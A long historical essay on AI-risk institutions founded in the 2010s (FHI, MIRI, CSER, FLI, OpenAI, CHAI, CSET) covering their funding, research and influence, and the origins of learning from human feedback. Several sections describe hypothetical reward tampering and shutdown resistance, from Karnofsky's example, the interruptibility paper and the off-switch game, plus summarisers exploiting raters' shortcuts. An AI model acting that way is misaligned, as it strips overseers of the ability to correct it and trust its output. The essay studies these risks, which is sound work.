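# Institutions founded in the 2010s to address AI risk, and their track record

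## What was founded between 2010 and 2019, and why

Advanced AI risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm from AI systems at least as capable as people. It includes loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it, and catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a powerful system to do great harm. Between 2010 and 2019, philanthropists, universities, companies and governments set up dozens of bodies to study or reduce the risks of AI. Many were small research centres or committees, but OpenAI grew from a non-profit laboratory into one of the largest AI companies in the world.

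Some of these institutions were concerned mostly with advanced AI, some hardly at all, and many somewhere in between, so we should be careful in describing what their founders feared.

### What the founders were worried about

Holden Karnofsky wrote one of the clearer early statements about AI risk while he led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) discussed "transformative AI", which he defined roughly as future AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

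Karnofsky's companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished misuse from accidents. Misuse could occur if AI sped up the development of some enormously powerful technology and an authoritarian government or a terrorist group got hold of it. Karnofsky illustrated accidents with a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind had built such a system to play Atari games, with the game score as the reward, and it played many of them very well. A far more capable system that could act outside the game could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, so that the sensor always showed the maximum, and then keep anybody from switching it off or repairing it. This would formally solve the problem the programmers set but be nothing like what they wanted, and the behaviour might not appear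 until the system was already quite sophisticated.

AI alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident from a failure of alignment was fairly unlikely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. He also reported that the people he had consulted disagreed very widely.

The most extreme outcomes fall under existential risk, which usually means a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, but usage varies. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, covers only human extinction and the end of civilisation, and excludes wider damage to humanity's future potential.

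AI ethics bodies, by contrast, deal mainly with harms from systems already in use, such as bias and surveillance. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace AI ethics and the concern with extreme risk to different origins. AI ethics drew on engineering ethics, computing ethics and the social sciences, and its people talk about fairness, accountability and power. Concern with extreme risk grew up among transhumanists (who welcome the prospect of a "post-human" future), among the "rationalists" of the blog LessWrong, and later in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how giving and careers can do the most good. People in this camp leaned towards technical fixes. Campos and Schiff admit that this is a simplification, and people in both camps want independent audits of AI systems and worry about manipulation and misinformation.

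This distinction matters for judging the record. A body that set out to reduce bias in hiring software did not fail because it ignored the risk of losing control of AI. But a government that took advice on bias can easily be miscounted as having acted on advanced AI risk.

### Two older institutes

Two organisations from the previous decade supplied much of the vocabulary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to speed up AI development. By 2005 he and his colleagues had come to think that a machine much cleverer than people might do them great harm, or even cause their extinction, and the institute turned to that danger instead. In 2011 its offices were still four apartments in Berkeley, California. It sold its old name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

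The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology writer and benefactor of the university. It closed in 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history, which Sandberg warns is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute started with three years of funding, and in its early period it employed only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Much of their work then concerned the ethics of enhancing human abilities, partly because academic funders would pay for it. AI became a major focus only from about 2010.

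FHI's researchers were attempting field-building, which means creating a research field by funding people, posts, conferences and research agendas. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its members would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract bright people, and move on once others had taken it up. Much of what philanthropists paid for after 2015 followed the same plan with far more money.

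### Why the wave came when it did

AI itself had started to work. In 2012 a deep neural network (a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple connected units) won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. *Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), opens with the point that recent improvements had been dramatic and that still more dramatic ones were possible.

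In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. Attendees at an FHI conference in January 2011, where DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke, received an early manuscript. It was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and sold very well. Campos and Schiff credit it with making AI risk substantially better known, and the timing of what followed suggests it had some influence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit based in Massachusetts, held its Puerto Rico conference on the subject in January 2015, and OpenAI was founded that December. But the book can't explain everything, since CSER dates from 2012, and both FLI and the ethics board that DeepMind obtained from Google came a few months before publication. Deep learning also produced striking results in the same years,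 so nobody can cleanly separate the book's effect from that of the technology it discussed.

Money is the easiest factor to see. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, Huw Price, a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* reports that they had no premises or long-term funding at that point. According to the centre's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015. The centre therefore had famous founders and worldwide press coverage for nearly three years before it had any postdoctoral staff, so ideas and prestige were evidently not in short supply.

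Elon Musk's $10 million donation to FLI in 2015 was a turning point. FLI distributed the money to researchers through a grant programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* also lists Musk among FHI's funders. Tallinn gave to MIRI and helped found both CSER and FLI. In 2016 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity with no special tie to this community, put £10 million over ten years into a new Cambridge centre. OpenAI's backers jointly pledged $1 billion at its launch but donated only a fraction of that.

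Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the largest steady source of funding. It dates its start in AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The organisation chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but had doubted that anybody could usefully work on it so early. He decided to go further in 2016 because he now saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He held that estimate with "moderate robustness" and said he would defend a figure of at least 1% much more firmly. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that there were technical problems worth tackling however distant the technology was. He granted that transformative AI might be more than a century away, in which case the work could come to nothing, and he described the decision as a bet.

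Open Philanthropy's individual grants were large for the field. It gave $30 million to OpenAI, recommended up to about £13.4 million over three years for FHI in 2018, and gave MIRI roughly $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million more in 2020. Campos and Schiff, using the funder's own data, put its total grants for the field at $330 million by 2023. That total includes grants made after 2019, and it may be wrong, because their chapter has errors elsewhere (it puts FHI's founding in 2003 and *Superintelligence* in 2013). If it is about right, the OpenAI grant was about one-eleventh of the total. Coefficient Giving reports having helped Moskovitz and Tuna give $4 billion, but that figure covers all causes, including malaria, housing and farm animals.

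### The bodies

The table is a selection, and it includes AI ethics bodies because governments and companies often consulted them alongside AI risk groups. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives founding dates for OpenAI, the Berkeley centre, AI Now, the Partnership on AI, DeepMind's research unit and the British centre. As of 2026, Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity lists CSER and its offshoot, the Leverhulme Centre, among its research centres.

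| Class | Body | Year | Founder or sponsor | Purpose | Status in 2026, or latest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres and non-profits | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price | Study and reduce risks of extinction or civilisational collapse | Active |
| | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies | Active in 2025 |
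| | OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others | Build AI that outperforms people at most work, to everyone's benefit | Active; a public benefit corporation under a non-profit |
| | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | Stuart Russell | Technical research on alignment | Active in 2025 |
| | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust, CSER | Study the nature, ethics and impact of AI | Active |
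| | AI Now Institute | 2017 | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Study social harms of AI in use | Active in 2025 |
| | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | Allan Dafoe, within FHI | Research on governing advanced AI | Independent of Oxford since 2021 |
| | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | 2019 | Jason Matheny, Open Philanthropy | Inform US policy on technology and security | Active in 2025 |
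| Company bodies | DeepMind's ethics board | 2014 | Google, on buying DeepMind | Oversee uses of DeepMind's technology | Membership never public |
| | Partnership on AI | 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Recommend good practice | Active in 2025 |
| | DeepMind Ethics & Society | 2017 | DeepMind | Research on AI's social effects | Unclear |
| | Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | 2019 | Google | Advise on Google's AI principles | Ended within weeks, 2019 |
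| Government and international advisory bodies | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2017 | UK government | Advise on data and AI policy | New name since 2024: Responsible Technology Adoption Unit |
| | High-Level Expert Group on AI | 2018 | European Commission | Write ethics guidelines and policy advice | Mandate ended in 2020 |
| | National Security Commission on AI | 2018 | US Congress | Advise on AI and national security | Ended in 2021 |
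| | Expert Group on AI | 2018 | OECD, a club of mostly rich states | Help draft principles for governments | Finished in 2019 |
| | High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | 2018 | UN Secretary-General | Propose international cooperation | Reported in 2019 |
| | New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee | 2019 | China's science ministry | Draft principles for AI governance | Issued ethical norms in 2021 |
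| Makers of principles | Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems | 2016 | IEEE, an engineers' association | Write guidance for designers | Main guidance dates from 2019 |
| | Asilomar conference | 2017 | FLI | Agree principles for beneficial AI | Text stands; nobody enforces it |
| | Montréal Declaration | 2017 | Université de Montréal | Draft principles with the public | Final text dates from 2018 |
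| | Beijing Academy of AI | 2018 | Beijing and national authorities | Research; issued principles in 2019 | Active in 2025 |

Nineteen of these 22 institutions were founded in December 2015 or later, and all six government and international bodies were founded in 2017 or later. Researchers and donors acted first, and states followed near the end of the decade. The status column needs careful reading because institutions closed for different reasons. Governments gave most of their commissions a fixed task, so a commission that reported and dissolved did what its sponsors asked, whereas Google cancelled its council.

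Nearly all the government and company bodies were advisory and had no power to enforce their recommendations. OpenAI was the main exception, because its non-profit board controlled the laboratory. Its operating company is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

### Three routes to influence

In an early overview of AI risk as a cause, Open Philanthropy listed what a donor could fund: technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education related to both. The founders of research centres with only a handful of staff hoped to make AI safer in three ways, and many of them pursued all three at once.

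One aim was to produce research that laboratories would use. For example, a researcher might publish a way to stop a system from tampering with its reward, and companies would adopt it because they wanted their products to behave. Karnofsky had once put significant weight on the objection that transformative AI would use such different methods that early work would be irrelevant. In 2016 he also saw little overlap between the people at the specialist institutes and people with real experience in mainstream machine learning, and he wanted leading researchers in that field to take up the problem themselves. Both concerns were reasons to emphasize field-building, which would leave more competent people to work on the problem later even if the early results proved useless.

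Others set out to persuade companies directly. Campos and Schiff describe a shift around 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle to a group whose leading figures were Karnofsky and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. MIRI's circle expected alignment to be extremely hard and progress to accelerate suddenly. The newer group thought the technical problems were more manageable and expected capabilities to grow gradually, so researchers could learn from each generation of systems. If that is right, it makes sense to work inside the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Employees had some leverage there because skilled researchers were scarce, according to Belfield, who quotes Hassabis advising them to "vote with their feet".

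Working that closely with companies carries two dangers. One is industry capture, where a body depends on companies for money, seats or access, and this bends its advice towards their interests. The other is ethics washing, where companies use ethics boards or principles to look responsible and ward off binding rules. It can be hard for outsiders to tell a captured adviser from an influential one, because both take part in a company's discussions and speak well of it.

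The remaining route ran through governments. Belfield borrows the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and a common policy aim; the nuclear strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard case. Drawing on earlier work in political science, he gives five conditions under which such experts tend to persuade:

- the issue is uncertain and in the public eye;
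- they can reach decision-makers and understand them;
- there are respected data, and their aims fit existing institutions;
- they get in at an early or technical stage of policy;
- they are credible, and more united than their opponents.

Belfield judged that AI researchers met these conditions fairly well in 2020, but that the opportunity might be shrinking as the issue became more political. He worked at CSER, so he belonged to the movement he was assessing. He was also writing about AI researchers' activism in general, including activism about autonomous weapons.

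Some donors did not want new laws, at least not yet. Karnofsky feared in 2016 that raising the profile of AI risk would lead to crude media coverage and then to premature or counterproductive regulation. He hoped to fund careful thinking about how governments and companies should respond in different scenarios. An institution's lack of legislative wins by 2019 is therefore weak evidence against it, unless legislation was its goal.

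### What counts as having mattered

An institution's influence has four levels: what it published (*output*), who adopted that work (*uptake*), whether behaviour changed (*conduct*), and whether risk fell (*outcome*). Each level is harder to establish than the one before, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

A 2018 campaign illustrates the difference between output, uptake, conduct and risk, although Google employees ran it rather than an institute. In April, about 3,000 of them signed a letter, the campaign's output, opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. In June, Google published a set of AI principles, which is uptake of a sort, and announced that it would not renew the contract, which is conduct. Neither the letter nor the announcement shows whether the risk from military AI fell, since the Pentagon could hire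 another company. Belfield claimed only that the campaign had paused relations between Google and the military for a time and perhaps complicated them for longer.

Even when conduct has clearly changed, a body's counterfactual impact is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the body not existed. Suppose a centre publishes a safety test in 2016 and a company adopts it at once. If nobody else would have devised the test before 2026, the centre brought it forward by ten years. If a rival team would have published it in 2018, the gain is two years. Somebody who thinks the two cases equally likely should credit the centre with 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 years. The paper and its adoption look identical in both cases, so the estimate depends entirely on a guess about what other people would have done. A full account would also subtract the value of whatever the centre's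 researchers would have done otherwise.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI illustrates this difficulty. Campos and Schiff report that critics argue the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened the technology Open Philanthropy feared. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier, so the grant hardly changed the pace of AI and may have bought some say over safety. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant. But if the money was so easy to replace, it may not have bought much say over safety.

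No one can assume that the effect was positive, either. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, shut down one of its core programmes because staff could not tell whether it had helped or had contributed to faster and riskier AI development. Environmental campaigners can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but the absence of an AI catastrophe does not show that safety work prevented one, since it might not have happened anyway.

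Funders therefore settled for things they could count. Dewey, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, conceded that growing the field might not be the right strategy, but argued that growth at least gave its supporters something to track. This is a reasonable approach when results are hard to measure, though it measures the size of the effort rather than what it achieved.

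## What the research centres and non-profits produced

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an unusually full record of its output. Its annual reports listed the sums it granted and, in 2016, the papers those grants produced. In 2015 it ran mostly on volunteers, and its main products were a conference, an open letter and a grant programme.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Seventy-nine people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers excluded the press and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economics of automation, on how and when people might build human-level AI, and on law and ethics. The only other topic, and the only one that dealt directly with loss of control, was the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical runaway process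 in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

The guest list probably mattered more than the talks. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee, along with Google's director of research and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky was on its panel. Karnofsky still complained in 2016 that the specialist institutes had little overlap with mainstream machine learning, but the two groups did spend a long weekend together at this conference. Tallinn paid for the conference, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's director.

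The open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Max Tegmark, the physicist who led FLI, conceded in FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) that the letter "merely spoke in vague terms", and contrasted it with the 2017 Asilomar Principles, which mention superintelligence and existential risk by name. Somebody worried about faulty self-driving cars could sign the 2015 letter as readily as somebody worried about extinction, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many researchers took advanced AI risk seriously.

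The letter did help to raise money. Kumar (2015) wrote in FLI's announcement of the grants, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, that the signatories included leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and that their agreement moved Musk to give $10 million. Musk said much the same at the time, though he was already worried about AI and might have given the money anyway.

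### What the letter asked for

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, spelled out the research programme behind the letter. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Much of the article concerns problems that were already close, such as unemployment, liability for driverless cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. Its computer science section divides the ways a system can go wrong into four areas of research:

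- verification (did I build the system right?);
- validity (did I build the right system?);
- security against people who tamper with it;
- control, meaning whether people can still correct it once it is running.

The article's most useful idea is the distinction between verification and validity. A proof about an AI system takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ misdescribes what people wanted. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof will catch this kind of mistake,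 because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" against which to check ψ.

Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of systems surpassing people at most cognitive tasks negligible, though they did not claim that such systems were likely soon. Experts had been wrong before: in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A modest investment in research seemed justified for the same reason that people insure their houses against unlikely fires. The analogy is imperfect, because insurance reliably pays out after a fire, whereas nobody knew in 2015 whether research done so early would be useful.

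### Where Musk's money went

FLI held two grant rounds under the programme. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) gives the number of applicants for the second, and *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners.

| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | About 300 | 181 |
| Sum requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
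| Sum of the listed grants | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Largest grant | $1.5 million | $276,000 (two grants) |

The Future of Life Institute put its first round of grants at $7.1 million in its annual report for 2015, but at $6.5 million in the later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 in addition to Musk's donation.

The $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the round, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy. Russell received $342,727 to work on aligning AI with human values, and a team at MIRI received $250,000. Other grants, such as those for a conference on automation and jobs and a study of AI threats to the financial system, had much less to do with advanced AI. The 2018 round focused more narrowly on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all cognitive tasks.

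The Future of Life Institute's grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers by the end of 2016, according to its *2016 Annual Report* (2017), and it counted 33 more in 2017. One of the best known is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. A robot might earn rewards both for sorting boxes indoors and for fetching boxes from outside, while its owner carries it back in whenever it rains. A reinforcement learner may conclude that going outside earns less reward, so the owner's interventions have changed what it tries to do. A cleverer system might learn to stop the owner from interrupting it. Armstrong and Orseau showed how to make some learners disregard the interruptions in their training experience, so that they neither seek nor resist them.

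The same list contains papers on hash functions and on privacy-respecting experiments. Stefano Ermon's team at Stanford, which wrote the hash function paper, had promised methods of probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy, according to the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Such methods could well make a self-driving car safer, but they have little bearing on a system that reasons accurately but pursues the wrong goal.

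Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the most candid assessment of the programme, but it is hardly independent, since Dewey had helped run the grants and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Its reviewers thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. They considered another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight other grants had gone to people within effective altruism who would probably have done something similar anyway. The reviewers had little confidence in these judgements because they had not studied the projects in depth.

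They had also grown more worried that researchers might relabel their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before, though they named no one. The low budgets puzzled them too. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect a single graduate student to cost. So "37 research teams" sounds like more people than the money could have supported.

However, the programme's indirect effects may have been more valuable than some of its grants. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language like FLI's in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him had more influence on government research funding than it had thought.

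### Learning what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper supported by Russell's FLI grant, is the characteristic early work of his Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was then a doctoral student. In inverse reinforcement learning, which already existed, a machine watches somebody act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. But a robot that watches you make coffee and copies your goal will try to get coffee for itself, when you wanted it to bring you some. The technique also assumes that you behave as though nobody were watching, whereas good teachers act differently when someone is learning from them.

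The Berkeley team recast the problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it. The team proved that a human who simply performs the task well, as if alone, is not necessarily playing the game optimally. In a simulated navigation task, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach.

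A follow-up in 2017, *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the idea to shutdown and showed that a robot unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the owner knows which is true. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

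The result is elegant but fragile. The advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes and vanishes if the robot is certain about what the owner wants. In 2018, AI safety researcher Ryan Carey showed that programming errors in the robot's model of human preferences could also remove its incentive to obey. And nobody had shown how to give a large neural network the right kind of uncertainty.

### Misuse and racing

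CSER's best-known contribution on AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper published in February 2018 by 26 researchers from CSER, FHI, OpenAI and elsewhere. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER were the lead authors. The paper looks about five years ahead and excludes accidents. The researchers argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper by doing work that had needed skilled people. For example, a criminal must research a victim before writing them a convincing fraudulent email, and software could do this research for thousands of victims. They also argued that AI would make new attacks possible. In one invented scenario, an assassin smuggles a bomb into a finance ministry inside an ordinary-looking cleaning robot, which cleans until it recognises the minister's face.

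The report mainly recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that researchers consider misuse before they publish. It presented catastrophic misuse as a nearer risk than the distant future, and gave officials recognisable threats to discuss. It did not estimate how likely any of the attacks were, so nobody could use it to rank them.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had a wider remit, and much of its output was on ethics, the nature of intelligence and how people imagine AI. A 2018 paper by its director, Stephen Cave, and Ó hÉigeartaigh linked the last of these topics to the risks of advanced AI. Politicians and journalists had begun to describe AI as a race between countries. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this talk could be dangerous even if no race existed, since it would make cooperation harder and encourage countries to compete.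 In a real race, they argued, developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety. They urged researchers to resist the race metaphor, though they had no way to measure how much harm it did.

### A survey by a very small organisation

AI Impacts began in 2014 as a project to answer questions about when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI, which together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The project's early work included an estimate of the brain's computing power using a measure designed for supercomputers, and a search through the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress.

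AI Impacts' most influential product was a survey that Katja Grace and four colleagues ran in 2016. They wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. On aggregate, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Nearly half wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

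These dates are weak evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. Only about a fifth of those invited took part. A more serious problem is that when the team asked about the automation of all *jobs* instead of all tasks, respondents put the 50% chance later, at 122 years away, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. The survey is better evidence of what researchers thought. It showed that concern about extreme outcomes was not confined to Oxford and Berkeley, and after 2016 nobody could fairly claim that mainstream researchers unanimously dismissed it.

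### Governance and security

Allan Dafoe's group at FHI, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI, won one of the two largest grants in FLI's second round. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divided the subject into the technical landscape (what kinds of AI may come, how fast, and what it takes to make them safe), AI politics (how firms and states will behave), and ideal governance (what institutions people would choose if they could cooperate). Much of the agenda stems from a fear that rivals will sacrifice safety to get ahead. It is a work of field-building, a long list of questions with few answers, and is useful only if other people take up the questions.

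Open Philanthropy launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown in 2019 with $55 million over five years, more than six times what FLI awarded in both its rounds. The centre wrote mainly for officials in Washington, typically about competition with China. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why advanced AI needs specialised chips. For some calculations these are tens or even thousands of times more efficient than general-purpose processors, so a developer stuck with old chips would face enormous costs. A few firms in the United States and allied countries dominated the supply chain, which gave their governments a possible means of control. The argument concerns national advantage more than loss of control over AI, but anyone who wanted to slow or supervise the most powerful systems could use the same facts.

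### Stanford's calmer panel

Many AI researchers who thought carefully about AI's future effects on society were not alarmed. Stanford began its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in 2014, planning for a panel to report every few years for a century. The first panel, 17 people led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published its report in September 2016. The panel considered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, including transport, health care, policing and work, and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to in the near future.

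The Stanford panel and the AI safety institutes drew on some of the same people. Horvitz, who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, also founded the Stanford study. Three of the panellists had been in Puerto Rico, and Stone won an FLI grant in 2018. The panel's conclusion is, strictly speaking, compatible with the open letter, since a danger can be real without being imminent. But the panel worried that exaggerated fears would hold back useful technology, while Russell and his co-authors wanted research to start before the danger was close.

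### Counting papers and people

Georgetown's centre also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications. In 2024 the observatory estimated that AI safety made up about 2% of AI research, with some 30,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022. It also estimated that the annual number of articles roughly quadrupled over that period. Its definition of AI safety is broad, though, and includes work on reliability and robustness of the kind FLI paid Ermon to do.

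Staff counts suggest a much smaller field than article counts do. Stephen McAleese, a writer on AI safety, tallied staff at each organisation and estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly half of them in technical research. There is no equally careful figure for the 2010s. Conference attendance is a poor substitute, because many of the 146 people at FLI's 2017 meeting worked mainly on other things. Four hundred people could not have written 5,000 articles a year, so most of the observatory's "AI safety" articles must have come from researchers outside the specialist organisations. The totals don't show whether the field had spread into ordinary computer science, as the funders hoped, or the label had come to cover work that computer scientists were already doing.

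Adding up the institutions' own figures would count some papers more than once, because the institutions shared authors and money. FLI listed *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* among its grantees' papers, and the Berkeley centre could also count it. Three of the five people who wrote the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers received FLI grants at some point. A count also gives minor papers the same weight as important ones. Ermon's team contributed four papers on probabilistic inference and related mathematics to FLI's list for 2016, whereas the survey would count as only one.

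## What AI companies took from them in ideas, people and money

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a method that companies now use, directly or in a descendant form, to train almost every chatbot. Some of the researchers had close ties to the institutes and funders that worried about advanced AI.

### Learning from human preferences

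In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people can judge but can't define. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and a crude one could go wrong in the same way as telling the vacuum cleaner to collect dirt. They cited Bostrom and Russell on this danger.

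Their method replaces the formula with a person's judgement. The person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model gives each moment of behaviour a score, r, and learns to predict the person's choices from these scores:

P(person prefers clip A) = exp(sum of r over A) / [exp(sum of r over A) + exp(sum of r over B)]

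If clip A's scores add up to 2 and clip B's to 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. A reinforcement learner then trains to maximise the predicted score while the person, who sees less than 1% of what it does, keeps comparing new clips.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in under an hour, with 900 comparisons. The system did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback. The feedback also had to continue throughout training. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so its rallies were very long.

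OpenAI's donors and Google, which owned DeepMind, paid for this work. Academics had already been publishing on learning from human ratings for years, so the AI safety institutes did not invent the idea. Christiano's team said its algorithm followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and others. The team's main contribution was making the approach cheap enough for deep learning. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

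OpenAI then applied the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a model's writing. The researchers used 60,000 to train models to summarise articles, which the models learned to do by copying whole sentences. People rated these summaries highly, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple shortcuts, which the models had learned to exploit.

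*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by an OpenAI team, refined the procedure. The team trained a model on examples of good summaries, then collected comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and optimised the summariser against it. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used this method to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which did what users asked. Raters preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with the same methods and slightly different data. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes a later variant, direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

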